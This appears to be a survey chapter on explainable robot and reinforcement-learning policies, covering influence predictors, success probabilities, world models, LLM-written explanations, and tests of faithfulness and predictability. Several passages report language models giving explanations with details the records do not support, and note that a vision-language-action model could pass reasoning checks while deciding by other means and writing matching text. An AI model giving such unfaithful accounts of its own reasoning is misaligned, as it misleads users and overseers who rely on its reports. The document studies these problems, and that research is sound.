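where *r* is the reward from that source and γ is a discount, a number below 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9 and a penalty of 1 for falling, the stairs have an influence of 1 when they are one step away, 0.9 at two steps and about 0.59 at six. Because the formula always takes the largest value, it measures how soon the robot could reach the stairs if it tried, not how likely it is to fall.

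When a user asks why the robot did not go up, the program simulates both routes and compares the average influence of each source along them. Suppose the upper route passes one, two and three steps from the stairs, and the lower route six, seven and eight. The stairs' average influence is then 0.90 on the upper route and 0.53 on the lower. If the goal's influence is about the same on both routes, the program leaves it out and mentions only the stairs: "If I go up, I fear falling down the stairs; going down feels safer". A person has to name the sources, provide a simulator and write the phrases, including the word "fear", which here describes a difference of 0.37 between the two averages.

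The researchers tested this with 81 people, who watched an agent cross a grid to a green square. Some coloured shapes on the grid were dangerous, but the researchers did not tell participants which. Participants predicted three times whether the agent would go up or down, and saw an explanation after each prediction. For the first prediction, the program made the shapes dangerous on whichever side the participant chose, so that everyone began with a mistake to correct.

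| Explanation | Both later predictions correct | Found it useful |
|---|---|---|
| Experiential | 86% | 81% |
| Map of the agent's values | 63% | 32% |
| Average Q-value for each route | 67% | 48% |
| None | 55% | – |

People who read the experiential explanations predicted significantly better than people who had none, but not significantly better than those who saw the map or the Q-values. They were significantly more likely than either of those groups to find their explanations useful. Each group had about 20 people, so 86% means 18 out of 21. The task also suited these explanations very well, because participants needed to know which shapes were dangerous and the explanations named them. Those who saw Q-values had to interpret averages such as 9.84 and 9.66. The study is good evidence that people can use a reason that refers to objects, but much weaker evidence about whether such reasons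 would help with a robot whose choices depend on ten things at once.

The researchers also built a harder case, an agent that gathers materials and makes tools to dig up a diamond, with 15 influence predictors. They report how closely the predictors matched the agent but give no results from users. In the simpler grid, the predictors' combined scores pointed to the same action as the policy 72% of the time, and 83% of the time where at least one influence was fairly strong. An explanation about the stairs is therefore more reliable near the stairs, which is also where people are most likely to ask for one.

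### The chance of success

A Q-value means little to a lay user, partly because it is in units of reward. Cruz and colleagues suggest replacing it with the probability that the robot will complete its task. Their example is a robot that chose to go left because this gave it a 73.6% chance of reaching its goal. They describe three ways to get this probability.

The simplest way to estimate the probability that an action will lead to success is to count. If the robot took the action in 50 training runs and succeeded in 40 of them, the probability is 80%. This requires a record of every step of every run, which soon becomes impractical. Another way is to learn the probability during training and store it in a table beside the Q-values. After each step, the program moves the old estimate part of the way towards the estimate for the next step, or towards 1 if the robot has succeeded. If the estimates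 are 0.5 now and 0.8 for the next step, and the program moves 30% of the way, the new estimate is 0.5 + 0.3 × (0.8 − 0.5) = 0.59. The table has a fixed size, and a neural network can replace it when there are too many situations to list.

The third way needs no extra memory, because it calculates the probability from the Q-value *Q* and the reward for success *R*. If the robot's actions always have their intended effect, the formula is

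probability ≈ ½ log₁₀(*Q*/*R*) + 1

with any result below 0 or above 1 moved to the nearest limit. Cruz and colleagues found that it agreed well with counting in their simulations, but it rests on an odd assumption. When success is certain and *n* actions away, *Q* is roughly *R* × 0.9ⁿ, using the discount from their experiments. With four actions to go, the formula gives 91%. With 20 to go it gives 54%, even though the robot cannot fail. The formula really measures distance, and distance resembles risk only if longer tasks go wrong more often. It also has no answer when the Q-value is negative, as it may be for a robot that mostly collects penalties.

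The learned table would let the delivery robot give a clear explanation: "I went round because I had a 99% chance of arriving safely that way, and 90% through the gap." The engineer would have to decide what counts as success, and the receptionist would not learn what might have gone wrong. The robot also chooses by reward rather than probability of success, and the two can favour different routes. If the penalty for a collision were 50 points, the expected loss would be 8 + 5 = 13 points through the gap and 14 + 0.5 = 14.5 round the far end. The robot would take the gap, although its success figures would make that choice look like a mistake.

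Cruz and colleagues say that they do not yet generate explanations automatically. Their program estimates the probability, but a person still has to put it into a sentence. They tested the estimates in simulations of a robot moving between six rooms and of a robot arm sorting objects, and also tried the room task with a real robot and one user. Their claim that non-experts will understand a probability more easily than a Q-value is very believable, but a trial with one user is weak evidence for it.

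### A picture of what the robot expected

All these methods require someone to name predicates, variables, reward sources or success in advance. Four of the five researchers behind experiential explanations later tried to remove this requirement in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues, 2025). Their agent learns a world model, a network that predicts what the agent will see next if it takes a given action. Many agents already learn one because practising inside the model takes fewer resources than practising in the world.

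The researchers added a second network, a reverse model, and trained it on the same recordings in reverse order, so that it learned to predict what the agent saw before an action from what it saw afterwards. A user who thinks the robot should have taken a different action supplies that action. The forward model predicts the result, and the reverse model generates a picture of the situation that would have come before it. This picture shows what the world would have had to look like for the robot to do what the user wanted.

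In the office, the receptionist might see a picture of the gap with a dull floor where the real one is shiny. Nobody would have had to think of shininess beforehand, and he could act on the answer by putting down a mat. But he would have to spot the difference himself, because the method automates finding and leaves selecting and wording to the user. The reverse model also generates a likely earlier picture rather than the one with the fewest changes. If the table was empty whenever the robot took the gap in training, the lunch guest may also be missing from the picture, and the receptionist may decide that she was the reason the robot avoided the gap.

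In the study, 70 people watched videos of four agents that tried to make coffee from a fictional recipe, with ingredients such as lava, and failed because somebody had changed the kitchen. Everyone also saw four snapshots from each video. One group of 37 also saw, beside each snapshot, a picture of what the agent had expected. Participants then chose one of four objects and one of four phrases describing what had happened to it, so a random guess would be right one time in 16.

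| What had changed | Correct with pictures | Correct without |
|---|---|---|
| A non-essential object was missing | 27% | 3% |
| An essential object had moved | 86% | 33% |
| Something blocked an essential object | 62% | 27% |
| An essential object was missing | 84% | 42% |
| All four scenarios | 65% | 27% |

All the differences were statistically significant. People with the pictures also reported less mental effort and took about the same time, roughly three and a half minutes per scenario. This is the clearest improvement among the studies of learned policies described here.

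The researchers acknowledge, though, that they had made the task easier. They trained each agent in a kitchen that never changed, so that it would fail if anything moved. Its expectations were in effect a memory of that kitchen, and participants could find the answer by comparing two pictures. A robot trained in a thousand kitchens would have no single picture to use for this comparison. Singh and colleagues also warn that the reverse model may predict badly in situations the agent rarely visited in training. They suggest that users could change a robot's behaviour by rearranging its surroundings, but did not test whether participants could do so.

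Some researchers show people well-chosen examples of the robot's behaviour instead of explaining it. Each example rules out some of the rewards the robot could have been given. Suppose a robot taxi loses one point for each step. If it takes two extra steps to avoid a patch of mud, the penalty for mud must be at least two points. If it drives through another patch when the way round is four steps longer, the penalty is at most four. These two short demonstrations show roughly how strongly the robot avoids mud, and a program can choose the next one to narrow the range further. The designer still has to list the features that might matter. The method also assumes that the robot earns as much reward as it can, which a badly trained robot does not.

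Narayan (2025), in *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, notes that there seems to be a limit to how well people understand subtle policies from demonstrations, even with tests and extra lessons. In her own study, participants also saw wrong demonstrations and had to correct them. The results suggest that correcting these demonstrations, together with putting their reasoning into words, helped participants remember the policy for longer. Such a course might be worthwhile for a maintenance engineer, but someone waiting for a parcel is unlikely to complete it.

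### When the policy is retrained

Suppose the engineer discovers the shiny-floor habit and retrains the robot on many kinds of floor, so that it now avoids the gap only when a chair is in the way. The explanation "I go round when the floor is shiny" was faithful before the retraining but is now false. When the floor is shiny and a chair is in the gap, the robot behaves exactly as before, so nobody watching would notice that the explanation was no longer true.

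A policy can change in this way even if the task stays the same. In Cruz and colleagues' simulation, two symmetrical routes led to the goal. Early in training, the agents favoured the door on the right because of the experience they happened to have collected. Later, the values of all the actions in the first room became similar. An explanation given early in training would therefore have justified a preference that further training removed.

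How much work retraining causes depends on what the explanation was built from.

| Explanation built from | What the engineer can keep | What she has to redo |
|---|---|---|
| A log and predicates | The predicates and their phrases | The log and the rule |
| A causal graph | The graph, if the world and the goals are the same | The equations, if the robot now visits new situations |
| A surrogate tree and a predictor of the next action | The causal graph | The tree and the predictor |
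| Influence predictors | The names of the reward sources | The predictors, which learn alongside the policy |
| A probability of success | The definition of success | The estimates |
| A reverse world model | Its design | The model, if the new training data differ |

The causal graph seems the most durable choice only because its equations describe the world, not the policy. It could produce the same justification for the far end before and after retraining even though the robot's reason had changed, so that justification was probably not about the policy.

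Updating the explainer doesn't tell users how the robot's behaviour has changed. Baier and colleagues list how to explain a change of plan or policy as an open question, but existing tools can provide a partial answer. An engineer can feed 1,000 logged situations to the old and new policies and collect those in which they choose different actions. If there are 60, she can apply Hayes and Shah's method to them and might find that in all 60 the floor was shiny and the gap was clear. The robot could then announce, "I no longer go round just because the floor is shiny." Someone should also tell the receptionist, who may still be putting down a mat every morning. The engineer would miss any change that appears only in situations the old robot never encountered, so she would need to log the new one for a while too.

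## Using language models to write a robot's explanations

Most programs that explain learned policies need a person to write phrases such as "the floor is shiny". A language model can supply these phrases. The engineer gives it some information about the robot and an instruction, such as "Explain this to a visitor in one sentence", and gets a grammatical answer in seconds. The older rationale networks needed training on about 2,000 explained moves to generate explanations for one arcade game.

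Wording an explanation therefore takes very little work now. Finding the reason is still difficult because it depends on the material the engineer gives the model. The model can often identify the reason if the material contains it. Otherwise, it can generate either a statement that the reason is missing or a guess, and a guess reads just as well as a true explanation. The four common designs differ mainly in what material the model receives.

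| Design | What the language model receives | What finds the reason |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the log | Messages that the robot's software printed as it ran | The language model |
| Rewording a record | Facts or causes that another program has looked up | The program that made the record |
| Describing the scene and the path | Detected objects and the planned route | The language model, by inference |
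| Writing before acting | The camera image and the user's instruction | The network that moves the robot, if it acts on what it wrote |

### Reading the robot's log

Many robots run on the Robot Operating System (ROS), a free collection of software in which separate programs exchange messages. These programs also write plain-text logs, recording, for example, that the planner has found no path. Developers read the logs when something goes wrong. In the log-reading design, a language model reads them instead and answers the user's question.

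Scheltinga's *Personalising Explanations for Robot Failures in Robot Operating System using Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* describes an earlier program that used no language model and could answer only two questions. If the robot's distance from its goal had grown and an obstacle was close, the program reported that the robot had changed its path because of an obstacle. A language model can accept any question, but a long log may not fit into its input. Some researchers therefore use a program that searches the log for the messages most similar to the question and gives the model only those. The search may miss the relevant message if, for example, the user asks about waypoint 3 and the message mentions only a wall. Scheltinga also reports that general-purpose models often misinterpreted robot logs and gave inaccurate and inconsistent answers.

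Scheltinga, a student at Delft University of Technology, tried to improve the answers with extra training. A simulated robot visited a series of waypoints while avoiding obstacles. On some runs it met an unexpected obstacle, and on others it could not reach a waypoint, for instance because the waypoint lay inside an obstacle. GPT-4o answered questions about 75 logs of these runs, and Scheltinga checked the answers by hand. Scheltinga then used the resulting 900 examples to train Mistral 7B, a much smaller model. GPT-4o rewrote the small model's answers for experts or non-experts, in three lengths.

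Seventeen roboticists compared original answers to five questions with versions rewritten for experts, rating both on six qualities. Of the 30 resulting comparisons, the rewritten answers were significantly better in 11, mostly on clarity and on how much they helped the reader understand, and none on accuracy. Three language models also rated the answers, and gave every version between 6.2 and 6.8 out of 7 for accuracy. One of the three, GPT-4o, was partly rating its own output, because it had written the training answers and the rewritten versions.

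Before collecting any logs, Scheltinga added messages to the robot's software to make the logs more detailed. This was sensible, since a language model cannot find a reason in the logs if the robot never recorded it. It also means that a person had already done some of the work of finding the reasons for the robot's behaviour.

In *Enhancing Situation Awareness through Model-Based Explanation Generation*, Gavriilidis, Konstas and colleagues (2024) gave their models a list of named values for each moment of a simulated sea mission. The values included the vessel's speed, its heading, the nearest obstacle and whether its "return" setting was on. Their best model scored about 0.98 out of 1 for semantic accuracy, which measures whether the speeds, places and behaviours in the text match those in the input.

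One of their examples shows how little this measure reveals about causes. A vessel is heading back to its starting point, and the model's explanation is that it has visited all its survey waypoints. Another answer in the same example states that a return can be triggered either by visiting all the waypoints or by a request from the people in charge. The listed values show that "return" is on, but not which of the two switched it on. The model's explanation may well be correct, but it would have scored just as high if it were wrong.

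### One log and two explanations

A log that links each event to its cause makes such guesses easier to catch. Suppose the office robot stops in a corridor for 40 seconds on its way to the receptionist, and its software keeps the following log.

| Time | Event | Recorded cause |
|---|---|---|
| 14:10:05 | Delivery started | Parcel loaded |
| 14:10:21 | Person detected 2 metres ahead | – |
| 14:10:22 | Laser scanner stopped sending data | – |
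| 14:10:22 | Robot stopped | Laser scanner stopped sending data |
| 14:11:02 | Laser scanner data returned | – |
| 14:11:03 | Robot moved on | Laser scanner data returned |

A correct explanation is, "I stopped because my laser scanner was sending no data, and I moved on when the data came back." A language model might instead produce, "I stopped to let someone pass, and moved on once the way was clear." Most people would prefer the second explanation, and much of it is true, since a person was there and the robot did stop and then move on. But the log does not list the person as the cause of the stop, and it has no record of the way being clear.

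Grounding an explanation means tying each of its claims to a record. A program can split the sentence into claims and look for a row that matches each one. "I stopped" matches the fourth row. "To let someone pass" would need a row that lists the person as the cause of the stop. The fourth row lists the scanner as the cause, so the program rejects the sentence.

The check works only because the log has a column for causes. A program that only checked whether the things mentioned in the sentence appeared in the log would have found the person and accepted the sentence. Without the cause column, the log would show a person and a scanner failure within a second of each other, and either could have stopped the robot. Ordinary ROS messages often record events this way, without their causes.

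The receptionist may then ask why the scanner failed. Suppose a cable had worked loose, but the robot has no way to detect this. A language model might correctly suggest a loose cable, since that is a common fault. The grounding program would still reject this answer, just as it would reject dust on the lens, because no row supports it. It could approve only "I don't know why the scanner stopped." Grounding can't identify a cause that the robot doesn't record, so to get a better answer, the engineer would have to add a sensor or a test for the cable before the next failure.

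### Rewording causes from a record

In *Personalized causal explanations of a robot’s behavior*, Galeas, Bensch and colleagues (2025) built almost exactly this kind of log for a robot in a retirement home. Whenever the robot's behaviour tree makes it do something new, a program adds a row with the event and the conditions that triggered it. The researchers hand-wrote a dictionary with a phrase for every event.

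Suppose a woman asks, "Why did my father, Alberto, have cognitive therapy today?" A trained classifier recognises which event she means and infers from her wording that she is a relative, not a resident or a technician. The program finds the latest matching row, which lists three causes: the camera recognised Alberto, he had a session that day, and it was the right time for therapy. It joins the dictionary's phrases for these causes with words such as "because" and "as a result". The text is correct but clumsy, so the program sends it to Llama, an open language model, along with her role, her question and an instruction to shorten it. She hears that the robot recognised her father, knew about his session and offered him the activity on its screen.

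The researchers tested four versions of the final step. For each of four events, they wrote three questions, one each for a relative, a resident and a technician. They used each version to answer all 12 questions, which produced 48 explanations. Thirty people, mostly staff of an electronics department at the University of Málaga, chose the answer they preferred for each question.

| What Llama received | Share of votes |
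|---|---|
| The causes | 6% |
| The causes and the question | 6% |
| The causes and the user's role | 16% |
| The causes, the question and the role | 72% |

The preference is clear, though the voters were only imagining that they were residents or relatives. But the preference is for the wording, and some of the popular explanations contain details that are not in the record. Galeas and colleagues published all 48 explanations, so anyone can compare them with the record.

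In one case, a daughter asks why the robot is moving around her father's room. According to the record, it had finished a request, notified the therapist and was now moving to random places to look for something to do. The answer that 87% of people preferred adds that the robot might help "by reminding him of his medication schedule", but the record doesn't mention medication. Although the answer includes the word "perhaps", the daughter could still conclude that the robot keeps track of her father's pills. In another case, 70% of people preferred an answer in which the robot says it selected Alberto's menu, when it had only asked him to choose.

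Galeas and colleagues state that their approach maintains factual and causal accuracy. It does until the last step, when Llama rewrites the text, and they describe no check of the rewritten version. A program like the one in the corridor example could have caught the medication and the menu.

Gaps in the log can also mislead. When someone asked why the robot had been interacting with Pedro, the program found no matching row and answered that the robot had not seen him. The missing row showed only that the log contained no such event, so an accurate answer would have been "I have no record of that."

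### Rewording facts about whole tasks

*Ontological grounding for sound and natural robot explanations via large language models* uses a different kind of record and an ontology, a formal vocabulary of things and their relations from which a program can draw conclusions by logical rules. A robot arm and a person inspect 12 metal cases for computer drives, and the robot leaves the cases it is unsure about to the person. One person did this with the robot 18 times. For each run, a program recorded the duration, the number of inspections and a "cost", the number of times the robot had been unsure.

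The program then compared the 18 runs in pairs, making 153 comparisons. For each of the three measures, it also found the narrowest range that covered at least 68% of the runs. It labelled a run typical if all three of its values lay within these ranges, and atypical otherwise. An existing algorithm wrote out the results in sentences such as "'Plan X' is cheaper plan than and is shorter plan than" another plan. Finally, a language model with 20 billion parameters had to shorten and simplify the text while keeping its meaning.

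The table shows the averages for three levels of detail. Reading ease is a score based on the length of words and sentences, and a higher score means the text is easier to read.

| Level of detail | Words before | Words after | Reading ease before | Reading ease after | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 28 | 19 | 87 | 86 | 0.71 |
| Medium | 742 | 105 | 68 | 81 | 0.87 |
| High | 1,789 | 132 | 48 | 85 | 0.79 |

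At the highest level, the model turned a text that takes about 12 minutes to read aloud into one that takes less than a minute. It failed badly once, when it cut a text from 4,876 words to 941 but made it even harder to read.

The similarity score, which runs from 0 to 1, is meant to show that the model preserved the meaning. It compares how often each word occurs in the two texts, ignoring common words such as "the". But "The morning run was cheaper than the evening run" and "The evening run was cheaper than the morning run" contain the same words, so they would score 1. The scores therefore show that the model kept to the same subject, but not that it got the facts right. No users read the explanations, and the researchers say that a user study would give a fuller evaluation.

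The language model also couldn't clarify terms that had not been defined for it. In the researchers' example, one plan "costs 0" and the other costs 3, which a factory worker would probably take to mean money or energy. A cost of 3 means that the robot was unsure three times, but neither the text nor the instructions that the model received defined cost.

### Describing the scene and the planned path

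Young and colleagues' guide robot has no record of causes, so its language model (Claude Haiku 4.5) has to use the detected objects and the planned path to infer why the robot turns.

Young and colleagues compared three versions. In the first, the model received only the objects and produced an announcement every three seconds. In the second, it also received the path. In the third, it received the path as well as objects from four camera images instead of one, and produced an announcement every two seconds. Each of the 12 participants walked two routes with each version. After each walk, they answered 14 questions about trust and seven about the explanations, on scales from 1 to 5.

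Average satisfaction was 3.30 with objects only, 3.74 with objects and path, and 3.26 with the more frequent announcements. Only the difference between the last two remained significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. Trust was 3.81 with objects and path and 3.49 with the frequent announcements, which was not quite significant after the same correction. The study is weak evidence that adding the path helps. It is better evidence that people liked the frequent announcements less than the objects-and-path version, although the two versions also differed in the number of images.

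Even that result may not apply to the people who would use such a robot. The two visually impaired participants did not report the overload that sighted participants felt with the frequent announcements. They also liked hearing about an obstacle more than once, first at a distance and again close by. The study had no silent version, so it does not show how much any of the announcements helped.

The system's failure to detect walls and support beams was more dangerous than its announcements of turns that were not there. Some participants had minor collisions with these obstacles. One of the researchers' example announcements begins "Clear path ahead". If a beam is missing from the list of detected objects, a language model will naturally describe the path as clear, and checking the announcement against the list will not reveal the mistake. The researchers do not report whether anyone hit a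 beam after such an announcement. In the version without the path, another example includes the instruction "Continue forward safely", though the model had received no information about the route or the walls.

### When the robot writes before it moves

All these designs add a language model to a robot that can already carry out movements. A vision-language-action model is a single network that receives a camera image and an instruction and produces the movements itself. Some of these networks write a few sentences of reasoning first. For example, when DeepThinkVLA is asked to turn on a stove, it writes that the knob needs turning and that the arm is close to it. It then produces ten small movements, receives a new camera image and writes new text.

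The text a network writes before acting may not explain its action, even though the network then uses that text as input. The network also receives the image and the instruction, and it may act on those and ignore the text. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* suggests a test for a self-driving car. If someone replaces "keep to the lane" with "turn right" in the car's text, a car that acts on its text should turn right.

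Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, ran this kind of test on DeepThinkVLA. The ten simulated tasks all take place in the same scene, so the robot cannot tell from the image which one to do. The researchers replaced the names of objects with those of other objects in the reasoning, the instruction or both. For example, "turn on the stove" became "turn on the cream cheese box". They ran 600 attempts for each combination. The table shows how much less often the robot completed the original task. The last figure is the sum of two that the researchers report.

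| Instruction | Written reasoning | Fall in success (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Wrong object | 20.8 |
| Wrong object | Correct | 38.0 |
| Wrong object | Wrong object | 85.8 |

The reasoning clearly influences the robot. When the instruction was wrong, correct reasoning recovered 47.8 points of success. But the robot also depended on the instruction. A wrong instruction lowered success more than wrong reasoning did, and even with correct reasoning, success stayed 38 points below normal, where the researchers had expected a gap of 5 to 15 points.

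Other experiments on the same model found a weaker connection. *Reasoning as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) reports that DeepThinkVLA succeeded 93.0% of the time with its reasoning and 92.7% with the reasoning left blank. This means a robot can write sensible reasons for an action it would have managed without them. The result doesn't contradict the stove experiment, because the instruction was still correct and the robot could use it.

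*When Reasoning Helps Action* (2026) tested smaller changes. The researchers altered one kind of claim at a time in the robot's reasoning, such as by changing "grasp" to "release", and checked whether the robot's command to its gripper changed. It changed in 18.8% of these cases, compared with 18.6% when they removed the reasoning entirely and 22.2% when they replaced it with gibberish. The robot's actions depended somewhat on the text, but they did not shift toward what the new words described.

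Trinh and colleagues may have found a stronger effect because they chose tasks in which only language identifies the goal. If so, when a scene allows more than one goal, a visitor could place some trust in DeepThinkVLA's statement of which object it is acting on. There is much less reason to trust its remarks about why it is closing its gripper. Results for one model also don't carry over to another. In an experiment that Trinh and colleagues cite, GraspVLA received reasoning that didn't match its instruction. It completed the task in the reasoning 94.2% of the time and never completed the one in the instruction.

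Some designers deliberately weaken the connection between a robot's written reasoning and its actions. *Training Strategies for Efficient Embodied Reasoning* (2025) describes reasoning dropout, which randomly removes reasoning steps during training so that the robot can later act without any. *Revisiting Embodied Chain-of-Thought for Generalizable Robot Manipulation* (2026) uses a similar technique, and its robot can write all of the reasoning, part of it or none. Designers have good reason to do this, since *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (2026) reports that written reasoning can make stronger models perform worse. But if a robot can act equally well without the text, the text may not contain the reason for what it did.

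An easier test is to check whether the text and the movement agree. *Do What You Say* (2025) describes a gap between a robot's written plan and the result of its movements. Detecting this gap is useful for safety, but it doesn't show whether the text is faithful, because a robot that writes "grasp the cup" and then knocks the cup over may have acted on its text clumsily.

Agreement between a robot's explanation and its movement doesn't show that the explanation describes how the robot chose that movement. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* compared a driving model before and after reinforcement learning on 200 examples. The predicted path often improved even when the written reasoning stayed the same or got worse. The researchers then trained a program to check whether the reasoning fits the scene, is consistent from step to step and matches the movement. Rewarding the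 driving model for passing these checks made its text more consistent. However, the researchers acknowledge that the model could pass every check while working out its path in some other way and writing reasoning to match.

### What the designs offer and what they cost

The strongest argument for language models is that they can answer questions nobody prepared for. Gavriilidis and colleagues argue that templates take a long time to develop and cope badly with complex or changing missions. However, when they asked 21 people, nearly all familiar with autonomous vehicles, to choose among explanations for three situations, 70% of the choices went to templates written by experts and 15% to the model's text. Most of the rest were for both. Each situation offered two templates and only one text from the model, so people choosing at random would have picked templates twice as often, but they picked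 them almost five times as often. The study covered only situations for which somebody had written a template, and in any other situation the model's text would have been the only explanation available.

Users can also reply to a language model. In the ontology study, the researchers tested the request "Make the explanation shorter". At the medium level of detail, the average length fell from 110 words to 63, and the text remained equally easy to read. The model decides what to leave out, and in the published example the shorter version still calls one plan typical but no longer mentions that the other is atypical.

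Adapting an answer to the user is harder than changing its tone. Galeas and colleagues asked their 30 participants to write a question in each of the three roles, and the classifier recognised the role in 76 of the 90 questions. A mistake could reveal private information, because anyone who says "my father" may hear about Alberto's therapy. The researchers suggest identity badges for relatives. They also warn that a robot could embarrass a resident by mentioning his health aloud in a common room.

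Another problem is that the model can give inconsistent answers. In the record of Alberto's lunch, the robot had just ended his therapy, and he either had no session that day or had just completed one. Llama produced one answer in which he had no session scheduled and another, correct one in which he had finished it. If his son heard one answer and his daughter heard the other, they would have reason to distrust both. The engineer could store the first answer that passes a check and repeat it. However, residents in an earlier trial had complained that the robot's language was monotonous, and the researchers wanted to vary it. A safer compromise is to let the model vary the words and check every version against the same causes.

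Checking adds to the delay, which can already be long. The researchers in the ontology study informally estimated that each explanation took roughly 10 to 20 seconds to generate on a desktop computer. For comparison, the office robot's whole detour took 14 seconds. Smaller models and faster hardware will help, and the guide robot can already make an eight-word announcement every two or three seconds.

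If a robot writes out its reasoning before it moves, the time spent writing also delays the movement. *Act, Think or Abstain* (2026) describes reasoning in writing at every step as a bottleneck and wasteful for trivial tasks, and proposes that the robot reason only when a task is complex enough to need it. This would save time, but the robot would have no written reasoning for the steps it judged easy. If a user asked about one of those steps, a language model would have to write the explanation afterwards from whatever the robot had logged.

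## Testing whether an explanation is accurate and understood

Both hand-written and generated explanations can be wrong about the robot, so someone has to test them before users depend on them. It makes sense to check accuracy first, because this needs no participants. The next step is to test whether people can use the explanation to predict the robot's behaviour and diagnose faults. Satisfaction comes last, because people can like an explanation even if it is inaccurate and helps with neither task.

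### Changing the stated cause

To test whether an explanation is faithful, the engineer changes only the cause it gives and runs the robot again. If the explanation is that the delivery robot went round because the floor was shiny, she covers the floor with a mat. If the explanation is faithful, the robot should now take the gap. She also changes things the explanation leaves out. For example, she removes the mat and asks the lunch guest to move, and the robot should still go round. *Faithful Action-unit Causal Reasoning for Counterfactually Faithful Emotion Explanations* (2026) uses both checks, which it calls sensitivity and invariance, on a program that explains its judgements of emotions.

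*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) combines the two ideas in a working definition. An explanation is faithful if it mentions a change that altered the decision and doesn't mention one that made no difference. Adapted to the robot, this gives a score:

faithfulness = (mentioned factors that alter the action + unmentioned factors that do not) / all factors changed

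Suppose the engineer changes 20 things that the robot's explanations mention, and 16 of the changes alter its route. She also changes 20 things that the explanations leave out, and 13 of the changes make no difference. The combined score is (16 + 13) / 40, or about 73%. She should also report the two rates, 80% and 65%, separately. An explainer can avoid leaving out a cause by listing everything in the room, and she might miss this if she looks only at the combined score.

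Some explanations describe a change that would lead to a different action, and these are easier to check. *GANterfactual-RL* (Huber, Demmler and colleagues, 2023) presents a program that takes a scene from a video game and generates a similar one meant to make a trained agent choose a particular different action. The researchers then showed each new scene to the agent. The share of scenes that produced the intended action, called validity, was between 46% and 70% for the five agents tested, and between 17% and 28% for an earlier method. The agents had five or six actions to choose from, so the earlier method did little better than picking an action at random.

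A true explanation can fail the test if something else would also be enough to cause the action. If the floor is shiny and a chair also blocks the gap, the robot will go round even with the mat in place. The engineer has to move the chair before she tests the floor. She should also repeat some runs without changing anything, because a robot with a noisy camera may take a different route for no visible reason.

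A high score still doesn't show how the explanation was produced. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) points out that a model could pass every test of this kind even if the cause played no part in producing the explanation. The Frogger generator could pass if it were explaining a program that happens to avoid cars as people do. Researchers accept this limitation because, according to *RFEval* (2026), they have no agreed definition of faithfulness and need something they can observe. The receptionist may not mind why an explanation is accurate, but the engineer should repeat the test whenever she retrains the robot, in case the explanations no longer match its behaviour.

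### Predicting what the robot will do

Simulatability is how well people can predict the robot after reading its explanations. The usual measure is a difference:

gain = accuracy with explanations − accuracy without them

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) distinguishes two simulation tasks. In forward simulation, people see a situation and an explanation and predict the decision. In counterfactual simulation, they see a situation, the decision and the explanation, and predict what would happen if the situation were different. Counterfactual simulation suits robots better, because an explanation that begins "I went round" already reveals the decision that people are supposed to predict in forward simulation.

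The gain from an explanation also depends on how predictable the robot is without it. *Self-CTRL* (2026) describes a language model trained to follow its own stated rules. Training raised the accuracy of predictions made without seeing the rules from 73.0% to 78.5%, so the rules had less room to improve predictions. An engineer can allow for this by dividing the gain by the error rate without the explanation. By this measure, a rise from 60% to 80% is equal to one from 90% to 95%, because both remove half the errors.

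In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) used this test on language models that explain their own answers. They had GPT-4 answer yes/no questions that need some reasoning, such as "Did Aristotle use a laptop?", and explain its answers. For the human study, they selected 50 questions and prepared seven follow-ups for each, such as one that changed "all" birds to "some" birds. Twenty-eight student volunteers saw the original question, the model's answer and a follow-up, and predicted the model's next answer. In a second phase, they also saw the explanation.

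| Follow-up question | Correct without explanation | Correct with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Adds background facts | 76% | 82% |
| Replaces a key term with a related one | 76% | 80% |
| Changes a word such as "all" to "some" | 82% | 84% |
| Reverses an assumption | 36% | 40% |
| Written freely by GPT-3.5 | 56% | 54% |
| Written freely by GPT-4 | 46% | 47% |
| Written freely by Llama 3.3 | 58% | 58% |
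| All | 61.4% | 63.4% |

Average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. Hong and Roth conclude that the explanations helped people, but they report no significance test for the gain of two percentage points in accuracy. Each kind of follow-up had 100 questions, so the gain is about 14 more correct answers out of 700. If the answers were independent, chance would typically shift the difference between two sets of that size by about 2.6 percentage points. Practice could also have contributed, since the explanations came in the second phase. The study provides stronger evidence that explanations increased people's confidence than that they improved accuracy.

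The participants' comments suggest that people predicted the model's follow-up answer well when the explanation contained a rule that the model applied again, and badly when it contained a persuasive detail that had no bearing on that answer. One participant read a comparison between mail carriers and more dangerous jobs and concluded that the model would judge police officers to be in danger. This was one of the cases in which people gave up a correct prediction for a wrong one.

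The instructions called the language model a "robot", but it only answered trivia questions, so the two-point gain can't serve as an estimate for a machine that moves. Users of a real robot can watch it, and they know less about its sensors than students know about trivia topics such as Aristotle. In the study, one model gave both the answer and the explanation. This resembles a vision-language-action model that generates text before it moves, but not a language model that explains a separate planner's decision from its log and may have even less information about that decision. The study's method can still be used for robots, but researchers should measure confidence and accuracy separately, and the size of the gain will depend on which follow-up questions they ask.

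### A test in an entrance hall

In *What Would I Do If...?*, Love, Andriella and Alenyà tested predictions of a real robot's behaviour, using explanations the robot generated on the spot. They left a humanoid robot in the entrance hall of a university building for eight hours a day over four days, where it tried to start conversations. The robot scored each person it saw by multiplying its confidence that it had detected their body correctly by an estimate of their engagement, based on their distance and whether they were looking at it. It then greeted the person with the highest score, or nobody in particular if every score was too low.

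To explain why the robot greeted someone, a program searched a causal model of these rules for a variable that would have changed the decision had it crossed a threshold. People had written the phrases for each variable in advance. The robot's tablet showed a photograph of the moment, with each person labelled, and one of three texts. A control group read only what the robot had done, such as "I tried to get Person A to talk to me." The explanation group also read the reason, "because they were looking at me". The third group read the reason and a sentence about whom the robot would have addressed otherwise.

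Each participant then imagined that someone called Bob was also in the hall and predicted what the robot would do if, for example, Bob looked away. A correct answer scored 1, a wrong one −1 and "I don't know" 0, so the average score is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones. Picking at random among the three predictions offered would give an average of −0.33.

| What participants read | People | Average score |
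|---|---|---|
| The decision | 30 | 0.06 |
| The decision and the reason | 31 | 0.23 |
| The decision, the reason and what would have happened otherwise | 31 | 0.03 |

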